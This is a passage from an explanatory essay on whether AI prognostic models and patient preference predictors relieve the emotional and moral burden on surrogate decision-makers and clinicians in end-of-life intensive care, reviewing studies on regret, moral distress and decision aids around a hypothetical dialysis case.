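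Lamanna and Byrne imagine a man with prostate cancer who can still make his own decisions. He learns that 90% of the patients most like him chose to watch and wait, and that those who chose active treatment regretted it more often. This information is useful to him, but his doctor would ask him what he wants to do rather than cancel the operation because of it. Mrs Hallam's doctors cannot ask her, so they have to ask Ruth and Martin.

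## The burden on surrogates, and whether a confident prediction eases it

Ruth and Martin will have to live with whatever they tell the doctors about dialysis. The strain includes emotional burden, meaning the stress, anxiety, grief or doubt that comes with deciding for another person. It also includes moral burden, the sense of being answerable for the choice, which includes guilt and the fear of having chosen wrongly.

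These feelings have different causes, so a prediction will not affect them all in the same way. Ruth and Martin would grieve for their mother even if the doctors decided everything. They may doubt the facts, because she might recover with dialysis. They may also be unsure what she would want, because their memories of her support opposite choices. If they refuse dialysis and she dies within days, they may feel that they caused her death. Months later they may regret the choice, believing that a different one would have turned out better. The prognosis bears on whether she would recover, and the preference prediction bears on what she would want. It is less clear whether either can reduce guilt or regret.

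### How common the burden is

The main evidence comes from *Systematic Review* (Wendler and Rid, 2011), written by the two bioethicists who devised the PPP. It covers 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates, most of whom answered questions months or years after making their decisions, which were usually about end-of-life care. The 11 quantitative studies found that at least a third of surrogates experienced a negative emotional burden from making treatment decisions, and the 29 qualitative studies reported this burden in many or most. The effects typically lasted months and sometimes years. Surrogates most often mentioned stress, guilt over their decisions and doubt about whether they had decided correctly. In nine studies, a few surrogates also reported benefits, such as satisfaction at having supported the patient.

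It is harder to say how much of this burden comes from deciding. The relatives of a dying patient suffer whether or not they make decisions, and Wendler and Rid could not always separate the effect of the decision from grief or from an uncertain prognosis. Eighteen of the 40 studies they reviewed had a response rate below 50% or did not report one, and 32 used American data. *Anxiety, depression and distress in family members*, a meta-analysis of research on the relatives of critical care patients, shows how high the background level of distress is. It estimates that 38% of relatives had clinically meaningful anxiety three months later (95% credible interval 30% to 47%), and it covers family members in general, including those who made no decisions.

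A better test compares bereaved surrogates with bereaved relatives who did not have to decide. *The trauma of surrogacy* (2011), a post about the full review on the palliative care blog Pallimed, reports that the few comparative studies gave mixed results, but the better ones found more post-traumatic stress disorder among the surrogates. People who had become surrogates against their will seemed to suffer most. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites French research in which a third of relatives in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. Making the decisions cannot explain all of that difference, because relatives usually face them only when the patient is likely to die.

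### Regret six months later

Researchers often measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, five questions whose answers convert to a score from 0 to 100. The Pittsburgh study, *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, measured regret after six months among 748 surrogates who had made life-support decisions. It found no regret in 27%, mild regret (5 to 25 points) in 54%, and moderate to strong regret (30 points or more) in 19%. *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients* (Gong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) followed 336 surrogates at a hospital in Hangzhou, China, and found high regret in 165 (49%).

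Gong and colleagues counted a score of 25 as high regret, whereas the Pittsburgh researchers called it mild. At least a quarter of the Pittsburgh surrogates scored 25 or more, so the two cities differ by less than the reported figures of 49% and 19%. Gong and colleagues also enrolled only relatives who depended strongly on the patient emotionally, and such relatives may be more prone to regret.

In both places, regret depended heavily on how the patient fared. In Hangzhou, 76 of the 97 surrogates whose relative had died (78%) had high regret, compared with 89 of the 239 whose relative was alive (37%). In Pittsburgh, surrogates' regret scores were about 10 points higher if the patient had died or was severely dependent after six months. A surrogate can feel this kind of regret even after a careful and reasonable choice.

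The decision to limit life support also seems to affect surrogates' regret. Among Pittsburgh surrogates whose relative had died within six months, regret was about 10 points higher when doctors had limited life support before the death (95% confidence interval 1 to 19). Both groups were bereaved, so bereavement alone cannot explain the difference. But few patients died without such a limit, so the estimate is imprecise.

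Gong and colleagues also found that surrogates who later had high regret had trusted their physicians much less. Within three days of the patient leaving intensive care, their median trust score was 54, compared with 78 among the other surrogates. The researchers used trust, anxiety, depression, household income and skill with online health information to predict which surrogates would have high regret, but they do not claim that distrust causes regret. A hospital could use such a model to decide which surrogates to offer extra support. In Martin's case, the prediction would be about him rather than his mother.

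### When doctors decide instead

If deciding causes part of the burden, relatives should feel better when someone else decides. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, examined this with bereaved parents and then with students. They analysed 19 interviews with parents whose newborns had died after a decision to limit life support. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, and the doctors had made it in the ten French cases.

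The American parents often described guilt and self-blame, while none of the French parents did. One American mother felt she had "played a part in an execution". A French mother said she had never blamed herself, because she had not decided to stop her son's life. In *Autonomy Gone Awry*, the wider study from which these interviews came, Orfali and Gordon likewise found that French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care and coped better with the loss. Yet neither group simply wanted the other country's system. American parents wished someone had spared them the choice but also wanted doctors to ask them, and some French parents resented being excluded.

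Botti and colleagues point out that the two countries also differed in ways other than who decided. French doctors gave parents less information about alternatives, American parents more often saw the medical team change, and trust in authority varies between cultures. Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which students at Cornell University imagined being the parent of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. Some students chose whether to withdraw treatment. Others read that the doctors had explained both options and then decided. In the first experiment, a further group read that the doctors had decided to withdraw treatment without mentioning that treatment could continue.

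Among the 158 students in the first experiment whose scenario ended in withdrawal of treatment, those who made the decision themselves rated their negative emotions at an average of 7.35 on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who knew the options but left the decision to the doctors averaged 6.61, and those who never heard about the alternative averaged 7.53. Leaving the decision to the doctors therefore brought relief only to students who knew the options. In the second experiment, the doctors continued treatment instead, and students who chose again felt worse than those who did not (6.97 against 6.25), whichever option they preferred.

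In the first experiment, students who chose withdrawal felt worse than those who left the decision to the doctors, even though they were more confident that withdrawal was the best decision (6.77 against 5.59 with the same information).

In the third experiment, the doctors told some of the parents that in their opinion there was nothing else to be done but withdraw treatment. Average negative emotion among students whose scenario ended in withdrawal was as follows:

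| | Parent chooses | Doctors choose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors describe the options only | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| Doctors add that nothing else can be done | 6.81 | 6.89 |

The extra distress of choosing disappeared. Botti and colleagues conclude that the doctors' statement made choosers feel less like the cause of the death. That is plausible, but they inferred it, since they did not ask participants how far they felt they had caused the outcome. In addition, nearly half of the change came from students in the doctors' group feeling worse. Of the three comparisons, this is still the closest to a family hearing a confident prognosis, because the parent keeps the choice but learns that one option is hopeless. However, a 90% risk of death is a weaker message than "nothing else can be done", and Ruth and Martin would have more at stake than students imagining a stranger's baby.

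### The argument for relief

People who expect predictions to help surrogates reason roughly as follows:

1. Much of the burden comes from uncertainty and from carrying the decision alone.
2. A confident prediction reduces both.
3. Surrogates will believe the prediction.
4. So the burden falls.

Wendler gave the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck an example very close to Mrs Hallam's case. A clinician tells the surrogate that the tool predicts the patient would not want dialysis, and that the team will act on this unless the surrogate has reason to think otherwise. The surrogate can object, but one who has no reason to can rely on the tool "instead of feeling completely responsible for the decision".

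Earp and colleagues make a similar case for the P4 in their 2026 article. They suggest that surrogates may feel the responsibility for the decision is not theirs alone, even if the predictor is no more accurate than they are. They also think the P4 could help an adult child who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and must now decide for that parent.

The argument also depends on the prediction not creating a burden of its own. If it does, surrogates could become more certain and still end up worse off.

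### Uncertainty, and carrying the decision alone

Good evidence suggests that surrogates find uncertainty about the patient's wishes hard to bear. In Wendler and Rid's review, surrogates frequently said that knowing which treatment fitted the patient's preferences had made things easier. Braun, Naik and McCullough (2009) offer an explanation in *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making*, drawing on interviews with African-American, white and Hispanic surrogates. They argue that a surrogate who is sure of the patient's wishes feels that they are reporting a choice the patient has already made rather than making a decision.

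Braun and colleagues give the example of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, who has said many times that he does not want a ventilator. When he becomes delirious, his wife tells the doctors this. They contrast her with a man whose wife has advanced lung cancer and is on a ventilator. He never discussed treatment with her, so he has to make a genuine decision, and he asks the doctors to do everything. Braun and colleagues suggest that doctors should first treat such a request as a sign that the surrogate needs help with the burden.

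*Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, a randomised trial, supports part of this account. Some patients planned their future care, while others received usual care. Six months later, surrogates in the planning group had less decisional conflict, meaning they felt surer about what to choose. Among surrogates whose relative had died, 77% in the planning group had stress severe enough to warrant treatment three months after the death, compared with 94% in the usual-care group. Planning seems to have helped, but most of the bereaved surrogates were still in serious distress.

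The experiments by Botti and colleagues show why knowing the best option may not ease the burden. People who made the choice themselves were relatively sure they had chosen well, but still felt worse than people who had not chosen. Doubt can also persist in a long and close relationship. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, couples felt that they knew each other's wishes, but one participant described a "nagging doubt" when deciding for a partner that was absent when deciding for oneself.

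Uncertainty explains some of the burden, but people who are fairly certain what the patient wanted can still feel guilty about causing a death. It also matters where the certainty comes from. The wife in the example can say that her husband told her what he wanted. A PPP may give Ruth a useful clue, but it doesn't mean her mother has made the decision for her. A P4 that pointed to her mother's own words would come closer to that.

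### What a prediction can settle

Some clinicians expect an accurate prognosis to make deciding easier. Mainali, Fontaine and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically ill Adults with Acute Ischemic Stroke*, say that correctly predicting a poor outcome could bring greater certainty, less decisional conflict, a sense of closure and the satisfaction of respecting the patient's wishes. They cite no study for these benefits, which are the panel's judgement. In the same passage, they expect an accurate poor prognosis to cause grief, a sense of loss and anxiety about the future, so a correct prediction could make the choice easier but still distress the surrogate.

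The guideline also gives reasons to be careful about who receives such certainty. It counts a model as reliable for counselling families only if the model has an AUC above 0.8, shows no sign of poor calibration when tested on new patients, and is supported by sound evidence. The panel assessed four stroke models and rated none of them reliable. For models that reach only a middle grade, the panel wants clinicians to tell families that the probability is "an estimate, subject to considerable uncertainty". This wording would probably comfort families less than a confident verdict, but it would be more honest. The panel also believed that most families would prefer a long period of uncertainty to a false prediction that led to the death of someone who could have recovered.

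A surrogate can have a correct prognosis and still not know what to choose. One participant in the study of older couples knew the odds in a hypothetical case but could not tell whether a 1 in 5 or a 1 in 10 chance of recovery was worth taking for a partner, because it was hard to judge how much risk the partner would accept. A preference predictor addresses that question directly, so using one with a prognostic model might reduce doubt more than using either alone. This would help Ruth and Martin only if both predictions were right.

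A prognosis might do more to reduce later regret. The Pittsburgh researchers cite psychological work suggesting that people regret a choice more when they know little about the alternative, because they can imagine endless happier outcomes. They propose that counselling surrogates about realistic outcomes could help. One of the American mothers interviewed recalled that the doctors could not give her any percentages, and said she would have chosen surgery if they had put her baby's chance of survival at 40%. If Ruth refuses dialysis for her mother, the 90% figure may limit the recoveries she can imagine. But it could have the opposite effect if she later learns that such models can be badly wrong.

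It is more doubtful whether a prediction makes surrogates feel less alone. One woman interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, who was deciding for her husband of over 60 years, said it might reassure her to know that other people had contributed to the tool. But the French parents had doctors who made the decision, whereas a model's output leaves it with the family unless a clinician also takes a position. According to the Pallimed post, doctors could relieve much guilt by saying plainly that a patient is dying and recommending comfort care, instead of asking relatives what they want done. This requires a doctor willing to make a recommendation, with or without a model.

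### Whether surrogates would believe it

Lucas Zier and colleagues studied how surrogates of critically ill patients interpret prognostic statements. Surrogates understood positive statements accurately but consistently read grim ones as more hopeful than they were, according to The Hospitalist's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill*. Some did not believe that physicians could ever predict survival accurately. MDedge's article of the same title reports that Zier and colleagues thought this scepticism could not explain the pattern, because it would have produced errors in both directions.

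These surrogates were interpreting statements about prognosis, and they might respond differently to a model's prediction. But nothing in the study suggests that a more confident statement would correct their optimism, which appeared when the risk of death was high. Ruth and Martin could hear "90%" and still believe that their mother had a good chance. The prognosis would then do little to make refusing dialysis easier.

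The interviews in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* are the best evidence of how surrogates might respond to a patient preference predictor (PPP). The 26 participants came from two academic and two community hospitals, and each had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. A moderator explained the PPP in detail and asked about its advantages and drawbacks, usually over 90 to 120 minutes. Twenty-one participants supported it, on the condition that it made surrogates' predictions more accurate. Some wanted to use it as a starting point for their own thinking, and one compared it to a road map.

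Twenty-four of the 26 participants said that the surrogate should decide whether to use the predictor. They reasoned that because surrogates are responsible for treatment decisions, they should also have the authority to decide how to make them. One participant feared that compulsory use would "computerize the decision". These surrogates wanted help without giving up control, so they might not welcome a tool that lightened their burden by deciding for them.

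The reasons for opposing the tool are less clear than the study's abstract suggests. The abstract says that all five participants who opposed it based their decisions on the patient's best interests, but the results section gives this reason for only two people and also mentions worries about biased algorithms and about the information the tool would need. Five participants, some of whom supported the tool, saw no need for a predictor in their own case because they already knew what the patient wanted.

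Participants only imagined a prediction, so the interviews could not measure whether a prediction reduces distress. Clinicians chose whom to refer and left out people they thought might find the interview too stressful. The researchers also excluded surrogates whose relative had died within the previous two months, except for one woman who still wanted to take part. The study therefore missed some of the people with the heaviest burden.

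### What happened when families received more information

Trials of decision aids and family meetings indirectly test the argument for relief. The most relevant is a multicentre trial of a personalised web-based aid for surrogates of patients on prolonged mechanical ventilation. The aid described the patient's prognosis and guided surrogates through exercises to clarify the patient's values. *Digital Tools for Information, Communication, Support, and Family Engagement*, a review of such tools, reports that surrogates who used the aid had less decisional conflict. But the aid did not clearly reduce their psychological distress, and it did not bring their view of the prognosis closer to the clinicians'.

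This result gives some support to the stroke guideline's expectation, at least for decisional conflict. We cannot credit the prognosis alone, because the aid also included the exercises on values. If surrogates' expectations did not move closer to the clinicians', something other than a more accurate idea of the outcome may have helped them. The trial also shows that feeling surer about a choice is different from feeling less distressed, so a study that measures only decisional conflict cannot show that the whole burden has fallen.

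Other attempts to help surrogates have had similar or worse results. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes a trial that combined emotional support for surrogates with frequent meetings between clinicians and families. The surrogates rated communication more highly, but their emotional burden did not fall. In another trial, palliative care specialists led meetings to inform and support the families of patients with chronic critical illness. The meetings did not reduce anxiety or depression and may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In the Pittsburgh study, surrogates who received support through a nurse-led programme felt about as much regret six months later as those who received usual care.

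*Care intervention on psychological outcomes among patients admitted to intensive care unit* summarises a review by Bibas and colleagues of 13 randomised trials of support for surrogate decisions. Only four or five of the trials contributed to each psychological outcome. The pooled estimates for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress slightly favoured the interventions, but all were compatible with no effect. The interventions varied widely, from ethics consultations to media such as videos or brochures, so some could be useful even if the average shows no clear benefit.

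One possible reason for these disappointing results is that information harms families when nobody helps them absorb it. In a Regenstrief Institute statement about an observational study of surrogates for hospitalised older adults, Dr Torke warned that information without emotional support "may be harmful to surrogates". An observational study cannot prove this, and the palliative care meetings in the trial provided both information and support without reducing distress. Still, a hospital that sent Ruth and Martin two percentages through an app would be taking a risk that the evidence does not justify.

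None of these studies measured surrogates' burden after an AI system had made a prediction about their own relative. The claim that confident AI predictions relieve surrogates is therefore an inference from research on uncertainty, decision aids and imagined cases. *Protocol for a randomized trial of a scalable, interactive tool* describes a planned study of 370 critically ill patients in seven American hospitals that combines a digital support tool for families with scheduled meetings. The trial will measure surrogates' psychological symptoms, which will add some evidence about digital help in general, but its design does not isolate the effect of a prediction.

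### When the prediction contradicts the surrogate

The argument that a prediction eases the burden applies to surrogates who have no firm view or whose view the model confirms. Martin thinks his mother would accept dialysis, but the preference predictor gives a 90% probability that she would refuse. The bioethicist Rahimzadeh fears that surrogates in his position may struggle to argue for their own view because they feel they now have a greater burden of proof. Martin, who until then had to weigh his memories against Ruth's, may now feel that he has to refute the prediction. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues add that a direct, quantitative answer may be psychologically hard to resist when families face such a complex choice.

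An accurate preference predictor may be hardest on surrogates who feel sure of the patient's wishes. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* notes that this confidence protects surrogates from stress, even though confident surrogates are often wrong. A predictor could improve the patient's chance of getting the treatment they would have wanted, but also take that protection away. It would then add to the burden it was meant to relieve, though the benefit to the patient may well justify this.

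A rough calculation suggests that disagreements would be common. Suppose a surrogate predicts yes-or-no treatment wishes correctly 68% of the time, a predictor does so 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in

0.68 × 0.30 + 0.32 × 0.70 ≈ 43%

of cases. When they disagree, the predictor will be right about 52% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. When they agree, they will both be right about 83% of the time, so a surrogate could take some justified comfort from agreement. In practice their errors probably overlap, which would make disagreements rarer and agreement less informative. At this level of average accuracy, a contrary prediction gives Martin little reason to abandon his view. A 90% prediction would be a much stronger reason if the model was well calibrated for patients like his mother.

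Earp and colleagues reply that surrogates already face a burden of proof, because families and clinicians often disagree and each side has to give reasonable evidence for its view. They want families to receive counselling that presents the prediction as one more source of evidence, and they want hospital policies to leave responsibility for the decision with people. They add that families who do not want to argue against a prediction could choose not to consider it. They also see value in disagreement, because it could prompt surrogates to explain their reasoning and notice whether their own emotional needs or finances have influenced them. They concede that this conflict could be stressful and that only careful testing can show how stressful.

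Martin would have to give reasons in any case, as the reply says, but a bare percentage gives him no reasons to respond to, while a doctor who disagrees with him can explain why and change her mind. Being told that his finances might be influencing him could also feel like an accusation. If he then insists on dialysis and his mother dies after weeks of treatment, he will remember that the model gave a 90% probability that she would have refused it. According to Pallimed's summary of Wendler and Rid's review, surrogates felt more burdened when they believed the decision in the patient's best interests went against what the patient would have wanted.

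The option to ignore the predictor also has limits. Earp and colleagues would use it by default if the patient was known to want it, which would make it harder for some surrogates to refuse. An anonymous reviewer of their article doubted that a voluntary tool would feel voluntary, especially if staff became distressed when a family departed from the predicted preference. Earp and colleagues accept this risk and propose small, controlled studies that record how much pressure people feel to defer. Such studies should ask surrogates whether they want a prediction before showing them one, because Martin cannot choose to ignore a 90% prediction that he has already seen.

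## The burden on clinicians, and what they expect from a model

Ruth and Martin may face a decision like this only once, but the intensivist, the specialist in charge of their mother's intensive care, may have had the same conversation with another family last week. She has to tell them how ill their mother is, answer their questions and perhaps recommend what to do. A nurse with no say in the decision will then help to carry it out. Confident predictions might ease the strain on clinicians too, but some of that strain doesn't come from doubt about the patient's outlook or wishes.

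### Moral distress

Andrew Jameton coined the term "moral distress" in 1984 for what clinicians suffer when they know the right thing to do but institutional constraints make it nearly impossible. These constraints include hospital policies, staff shortages and the authority of doctors over nurses. In *Moral distress*, Brown and Solbakk (2026) reviewed 58 papers on the concept. Of these, 25 define it by external constraints alone, 19 add constraints within the clinician, such as a lack of courage, and 14 use broader definitions. Brown and Solbakk describe moral distress as a collision between "I must" and "I can't". In their account, a clinician can suffer it if she only believes she knows what is right, because a mistaken conviction feels the same as a correct one.

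Other feelings are easy to confuse with moral distress. A doctor who cannot tell whether dialysis would be right for Mrs Hallam is morally uncertain. A doctor who feels guilty believes she has already done something wrong. A doctor who fears legal consequences may be quite sure that she acted well. Clinicians also feel sad when patients die. *Addressing neonatal intensive care unit clinicians' distress via interprofessional meetings* suggests that relieving all distress is probably not achievable, and perhaps not appropriate, because sadness is part of the work.

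Researchers disagree about whether distress from uncertainty counts as moral distress. Jameton kept the two separate, but *What is 'moral distress'?*, a synthesis of the literature, describes later work that includes uncertainty. The critical care nurses in *What is 'moral distress' in nursing?* described distress from feeling conflicted, uncertain and torn. Their accounts are good evidence that uncertainty causes distress. The distinction between uncertainty and constraint is still useful here, because a prediction can reduce uncertainty about the patient's outlook but cannot remove a constraint.

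Suppose Mrs Hallam's nurse thinks dialysis would only prolong her dying, and Martin insists on it. A prediction of a 90% risk of death would strengthen the nurse's conviction without changing Martin's mind, so the nurse's moral distress could well increase. A more hopeful forecast than she expected might help her more, by showing that the treatment could benefit Mrs Hallam. One neonatologist in *At the edge of viability*, an interview study from Türkiye, described knowing that treatment no longer made sense but being unable to stop it, because "stopping creates another kind of responsibility".

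Conflicts like the nurse's seem to be a leading cause of moral distress. *Reducing moral distress through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Devireddy, Shukla et al., 2025) surveyed staff in an American neonatal intensive care unit. Both doctors and nurses gave the highest distress score to continuing life support at the family's wish when they thought it was not in the child's best interest. *Clinicians' Perceptions About Institutional Factors in Moral Distress* (Brender, Axelrod et al., 2025) drew on 122 interviews with clinicians and administrators at four academic hospitals on the US West Coast. Participants said that a hospital's culture and structures could worsen, prevent or ease distress over treatment that may not benefit the patient; a prognostic model does not change those structures.

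### How a clinician's burden differs from a relative's

Clinicians face this burden repeatedly. Of the 137 staff who completed both of Devireddy and colleagues' questionnaires at the start, 72 (53%) had experienced at least four deaths on the unit in the past year, and six had experienced more than 15. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* warns that repeated exposure to emotionally demanding situations may contribute to burnout and compassion fatigue, in which clinicians gradually lose the ability to feel for their patients. Repetition also gives clinicians, unlike surrogates, a reason to rely on a tool, since any relief from worry it offers can recur every week.

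Clinicians also carry a professional burden because, unlike a relative who speaks for one person, they have to meet professional standards and work with colleagues who may disagree. In the newborn unit, doctors described ethical distress at inheriting other doctors' care plans, and nurses described the emotional strain of carrying out plans that others had made. A prediction could therefore ease the burden on the doctor who makes a decision without helping the nurse who carries it out.

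Clinicians also have to break bad news to families. Doctors on the same unit felt burdened by their "ownership" of communication, especially when they had to guide parents without good data. *End‐of‐Life Care Experiences, Attitudes and Perceptions of Intensive Care Clinicians*, a review of research from Middle Eastern countries, also identifies contact with families as a significant source of distress. Some relatives become angry when staff bring up dying, and others refuse to accept that the patient might die.

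A doctor who makes a recommendation takes on an even greater burden. The French doctors described earlier went further and decided for the parents, but interviews with parents cannot show how this affected the doctors.

### Confirming a view the doctor already holds

A model might relieve the intensivist in three ways. It could confirm what she already thinks, for instance that Mrs Hallam is dying. It could make her feel able to raise a hard subject, because a 90% risk of death is a reason to speak to the children today. Or it could make her feel less to blame if the decision later looks wrong, because she can tell herself, or others, that she followed the model.

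The broadest evidence on clinicians using models to confirm their own judgement comes from *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models* (Hu, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 15 studies of clinicians' views on models for sudden brain conditions such as stroke and head injury. In six studies, clinicians said that a model reassured them about their judgement, which made less experienced staff feel more secure. In three, clinicians felt that models reduced their autonomy. These figures count the studies that mention each theme, not the clinicians who felt that way, so they don't show that reassurance is twice as common as loss of autonomy.

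The same tool can both reassure doctors and limit their autonomy. In a New Zealand study in the review, 11 general practitioners tried software for patients with a suspected transient stroke. It added credence to their assessments, but it impinged on their autonomy when they had no option to override it. Doctors need that option only when they disagree with the output, so whether the software reassures or limits them may depend largely on whether its output matches their own judgment.

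Most of the reviewed studies had little to do with stopping treatment. Several were about whether children with head injuries needed a scan, and one of Hu and colleagues' examples of reassurance is greater confidence in discharging patients. The study closest to Mrs Hallam's case asked 20 American physicians about IMPACT, a prognostic model for traumatic brain injury, and how they give a prognosis to surrogates. For that study, the review lists less variation between physicians as the benefit, rather than reassurance. The physicians distrusted the underlying data and feared misleading families. In Uganda, clinicians who tried a risk calculator for brain injury were reluctant to use it in end-of-life decisions. Only five of the 15 studies evaluated a model that clinicians had started to use. The review therefore supports the use of models as confirmation much better for routine decisions than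 for decisions about life support.

In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) looked back at how hospital doctors responded to AI alerts about patients at high risk of death. When the doctor agreed with the alert, staff were much more likely to document a conversation about the goals of care, refer the patient to palliative care or change the patient's resuscitation status. This fits with doctors acting on a prediction when it matches their own view. But a doctor who already expected the patient to die might have done the same without an alert, and the records do not show how anyone felt.

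Agreement from colleagues is another kind of confirmation. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) built a tool that estimates what other intensivists would do, rather than what will happen to a patient or what the patient would want. They invited 75 intensivists and fellows (doctors training in intensive care) at two Amsterdam hospitals, and 36 completed the experiment. For each of 25 invented patients, participants chose whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The cases varied in features such as age, frailty, expected organ damage, and whether the patient or family would find future disability acceptable.

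From these choices the researchers estimated how much each feature counts. The model adds up the weights to give a score *C* for continuing and a score *T* for the one-week trial, with withdrawal fixed at zero. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is then

share = exp(*C*) / (exp(*C*) + exp(*T*) + 1)

Each additional 15 years of age lowers *C* by 1.85. The odds that a doctor would continue treatment rather than withdraw it are about one-sixth as high for a 70-year-old as for an otherwise identical 55-year-old, since exp(−1.85) ≈ 0.16.

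A doctor who enters a patient's details sees the predicted percentages, with colours showing which features favour continuing or stopping. In the published example, 9% of intensivists would continue. An intensivist who favoured stopping might feel less alone seeing that number, but one who wanted to continue would learn she was in a small minority. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may reinforce majority opinion. They think showing percentages instead of advice partly reduces this risk.

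The 9% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from a few dozen doctors in one city judging hypothetical patients. Agreement among doctors does not show that the patient would agree, and Thoral and colleagues note that in similar experiments the general public chose withdrawal more often than clinicians did. The researchers did not measure whether the tool reduced anyone's distress, and four of them own, co-founded or work for the company behind the technology.

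An ordinary prognostic model's prediction may also be less independent of clinicians' judgement than it seems, because of the self-fulfilling prophecies described earlier. If the prediction matches the intensivist's own prognosis, she could be counting her profession's past judgement as new evidence about Mrs Hallam.

### Permission to raise a hard subject

In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 clinicians, including oncologists, nurses and social workers, at cancer clinics in New York. ALERT estimates whether a patient with advanced cancer will die within six months, and is meant to prompt earlier conversations about the patient's wishes. The interviews lasted about half an hour each and took place before the hospital introduced the model.

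The researchers report that clinicians expected the prediction's objectivity to ease their distress in planning end-of-life treatment, but the interviews they quote support a narrower claim. One oncologist admitted being too ready to start chemotherapy in very ill, newly diagnosed inpatients, and wanted data about the individual patient to help explain to families why it was reasonable not to offer it. This is permission as the term is used here, because the oncologist already suspected that treatment was a mistake and wanted support for saying so.

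The remark about emotion came from a social worker who had seen how hard oncologists found it to tell patients they had grown close to that there was no more treatment to give. The social worker thought the model might "temper some oncologists' optimism" about such patients. This was an observer's guess about colleagues, and tempering optimism is different from easing distress. An oncologist who learns that a favourite patient will probably die within six months may have a better conversation with that patient but be more distressed as a result.

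Others in the group were more cautious. One oncologist wanted to see how accurate ALERT was before changing any decision. Another feared that a prediction would disturb the peace that many patients reach as they decline.

Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, found a clearer wish for permission. They interviewed 18 doctors training in family medicine in Canada, four of them twice, about an imaginary tool that accurately predicts how many weeks a patient has left. One resident said they struggled to give patients a number and so shied away from saying anything. Another expected that certainty would allow clear expectations and goals of care. A third thought a definite "deadline" would help the doctor, patient and family accept what was coming.

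However, the interviewers had stipulated in their question that the model was accurate. When asked about real tools, residents said they would take the output with "a grain of salt", and some doubted that a machine could ever be completely right. If doctors feel freer to speak because a prediction is certain, an estimate with a suitably wide interval may help them much less, and a model that overstated its confidence would give them more relief than a better model.

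There is some evidence that predictions change what doctors do. In the randomised trial *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, predictions combined with prompts to oncologists raised the share of high-risk encounters that included a serious illness conversation from 3.4% to 13.5%. This result doesn't show whether oncologists found the conversations easier.

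### Carrying the blame

Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, asked 400 German doctors about preference predictors. Half were anaesthesiologists and half were internists. They came from an online panel and received 10 euros each. The doctors imagined that their hospital's software would include a preference predictor in a few years, then rated statements and wrote down the opportunities and risks they saw.

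On the whole, the doctors were hesitant about such a tool. Those who found ethically difficult situations more stressful viewed it only slightly more favourably, with a correlation of 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is weak support for the idea that doctors want the tool to relieve their own burden. Stress had the same correlation with finding clinical ethics services useful. In these services, trained people help staff and families talk a case through, and the doctors as a group thought better of them than of the tool. Stressed doctors seem slightly more open to help of any kind, not to a predictor in particular.

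The doctors expected a predictor to reduce the stress on surrogates. When they described its opportunities in their own words, they most often mentioned faster decisions (122 doctors), objectivity (88) and benefits to the procedure (50). Relief from blame was not a common hope, but it came up among their fears. One doctor worried that people would assume the program was responsible and stop thinking for themselves. Another expected a computer's decision to create a false sense of security that could later lead to "conflicts of conscience".

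This last worry suggests that handing over blame may bring only brief relief. An intensivist who let the 90% figure decide could feel relieved that evening, then wonder months later why she had not asked Martin more about his mother's cancer treatment.

The neurology review's evidence on legal blame is mixed. In two of its studies, clinicians welcomed tools that might protect them in court. In three, they worried about accountability, including who would answer for a mistake and what would happen if they did not follow the output. A model can therefore add a new legal worry while removing an old one. Benzinger and colleagues report that their respondents rarely raised unclear responsibility or liability. This is weak evidence that doctors don't want something else to take the blame, because they may not readily admit to wanting that, even in an anonymous survey. Still, relief from legal blame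 has much less support than the other two kinds of relief. Permission has the strongest support for end-of-life care, because clinicians expect it and the trial shows a matching change in behaviour.

### What researchers have measured

Almost all of this evidence is about what clinicians expect. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured clinicians' distress before and after they started using a prognostic model or a preference predictor. *Mapping study on AI-based technologies in palliative care* (2025) covered 57 studies, of which 12 developed or tested machine-learning models to predict outcomes such as death. Only two of those 12 applied a model prospectively in a clinical setting. Some studies reported that clinicians felt more confident, but these findings were mostly based on qualitative reports or small pilots.

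In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (2026), clinicians reported better wellbeing and a lower mental load when an AI tool had supplied information about a patient before a mental health assessment. The relief of starting an appointment well prepared is different from feeling at peace with a decision to stop dialysis. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) study moral distress as a possible influence on how nurses respond to alerts, but not whether the alerts might reduce it.

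The closest before-and-after measurement concerns staff meetings rather than a model. Devireddy and colleagues surveyed the newborn unit because it was about to start a weekly one-hour meeting with the palliative care team. At each meeting, staff discussed two to four very ill babies, covering pain, goals of care, and the family's strengths and difficulties. Each discussion opened with a medical update that included the senior doctor's own estimate of the baby's chance of survival.

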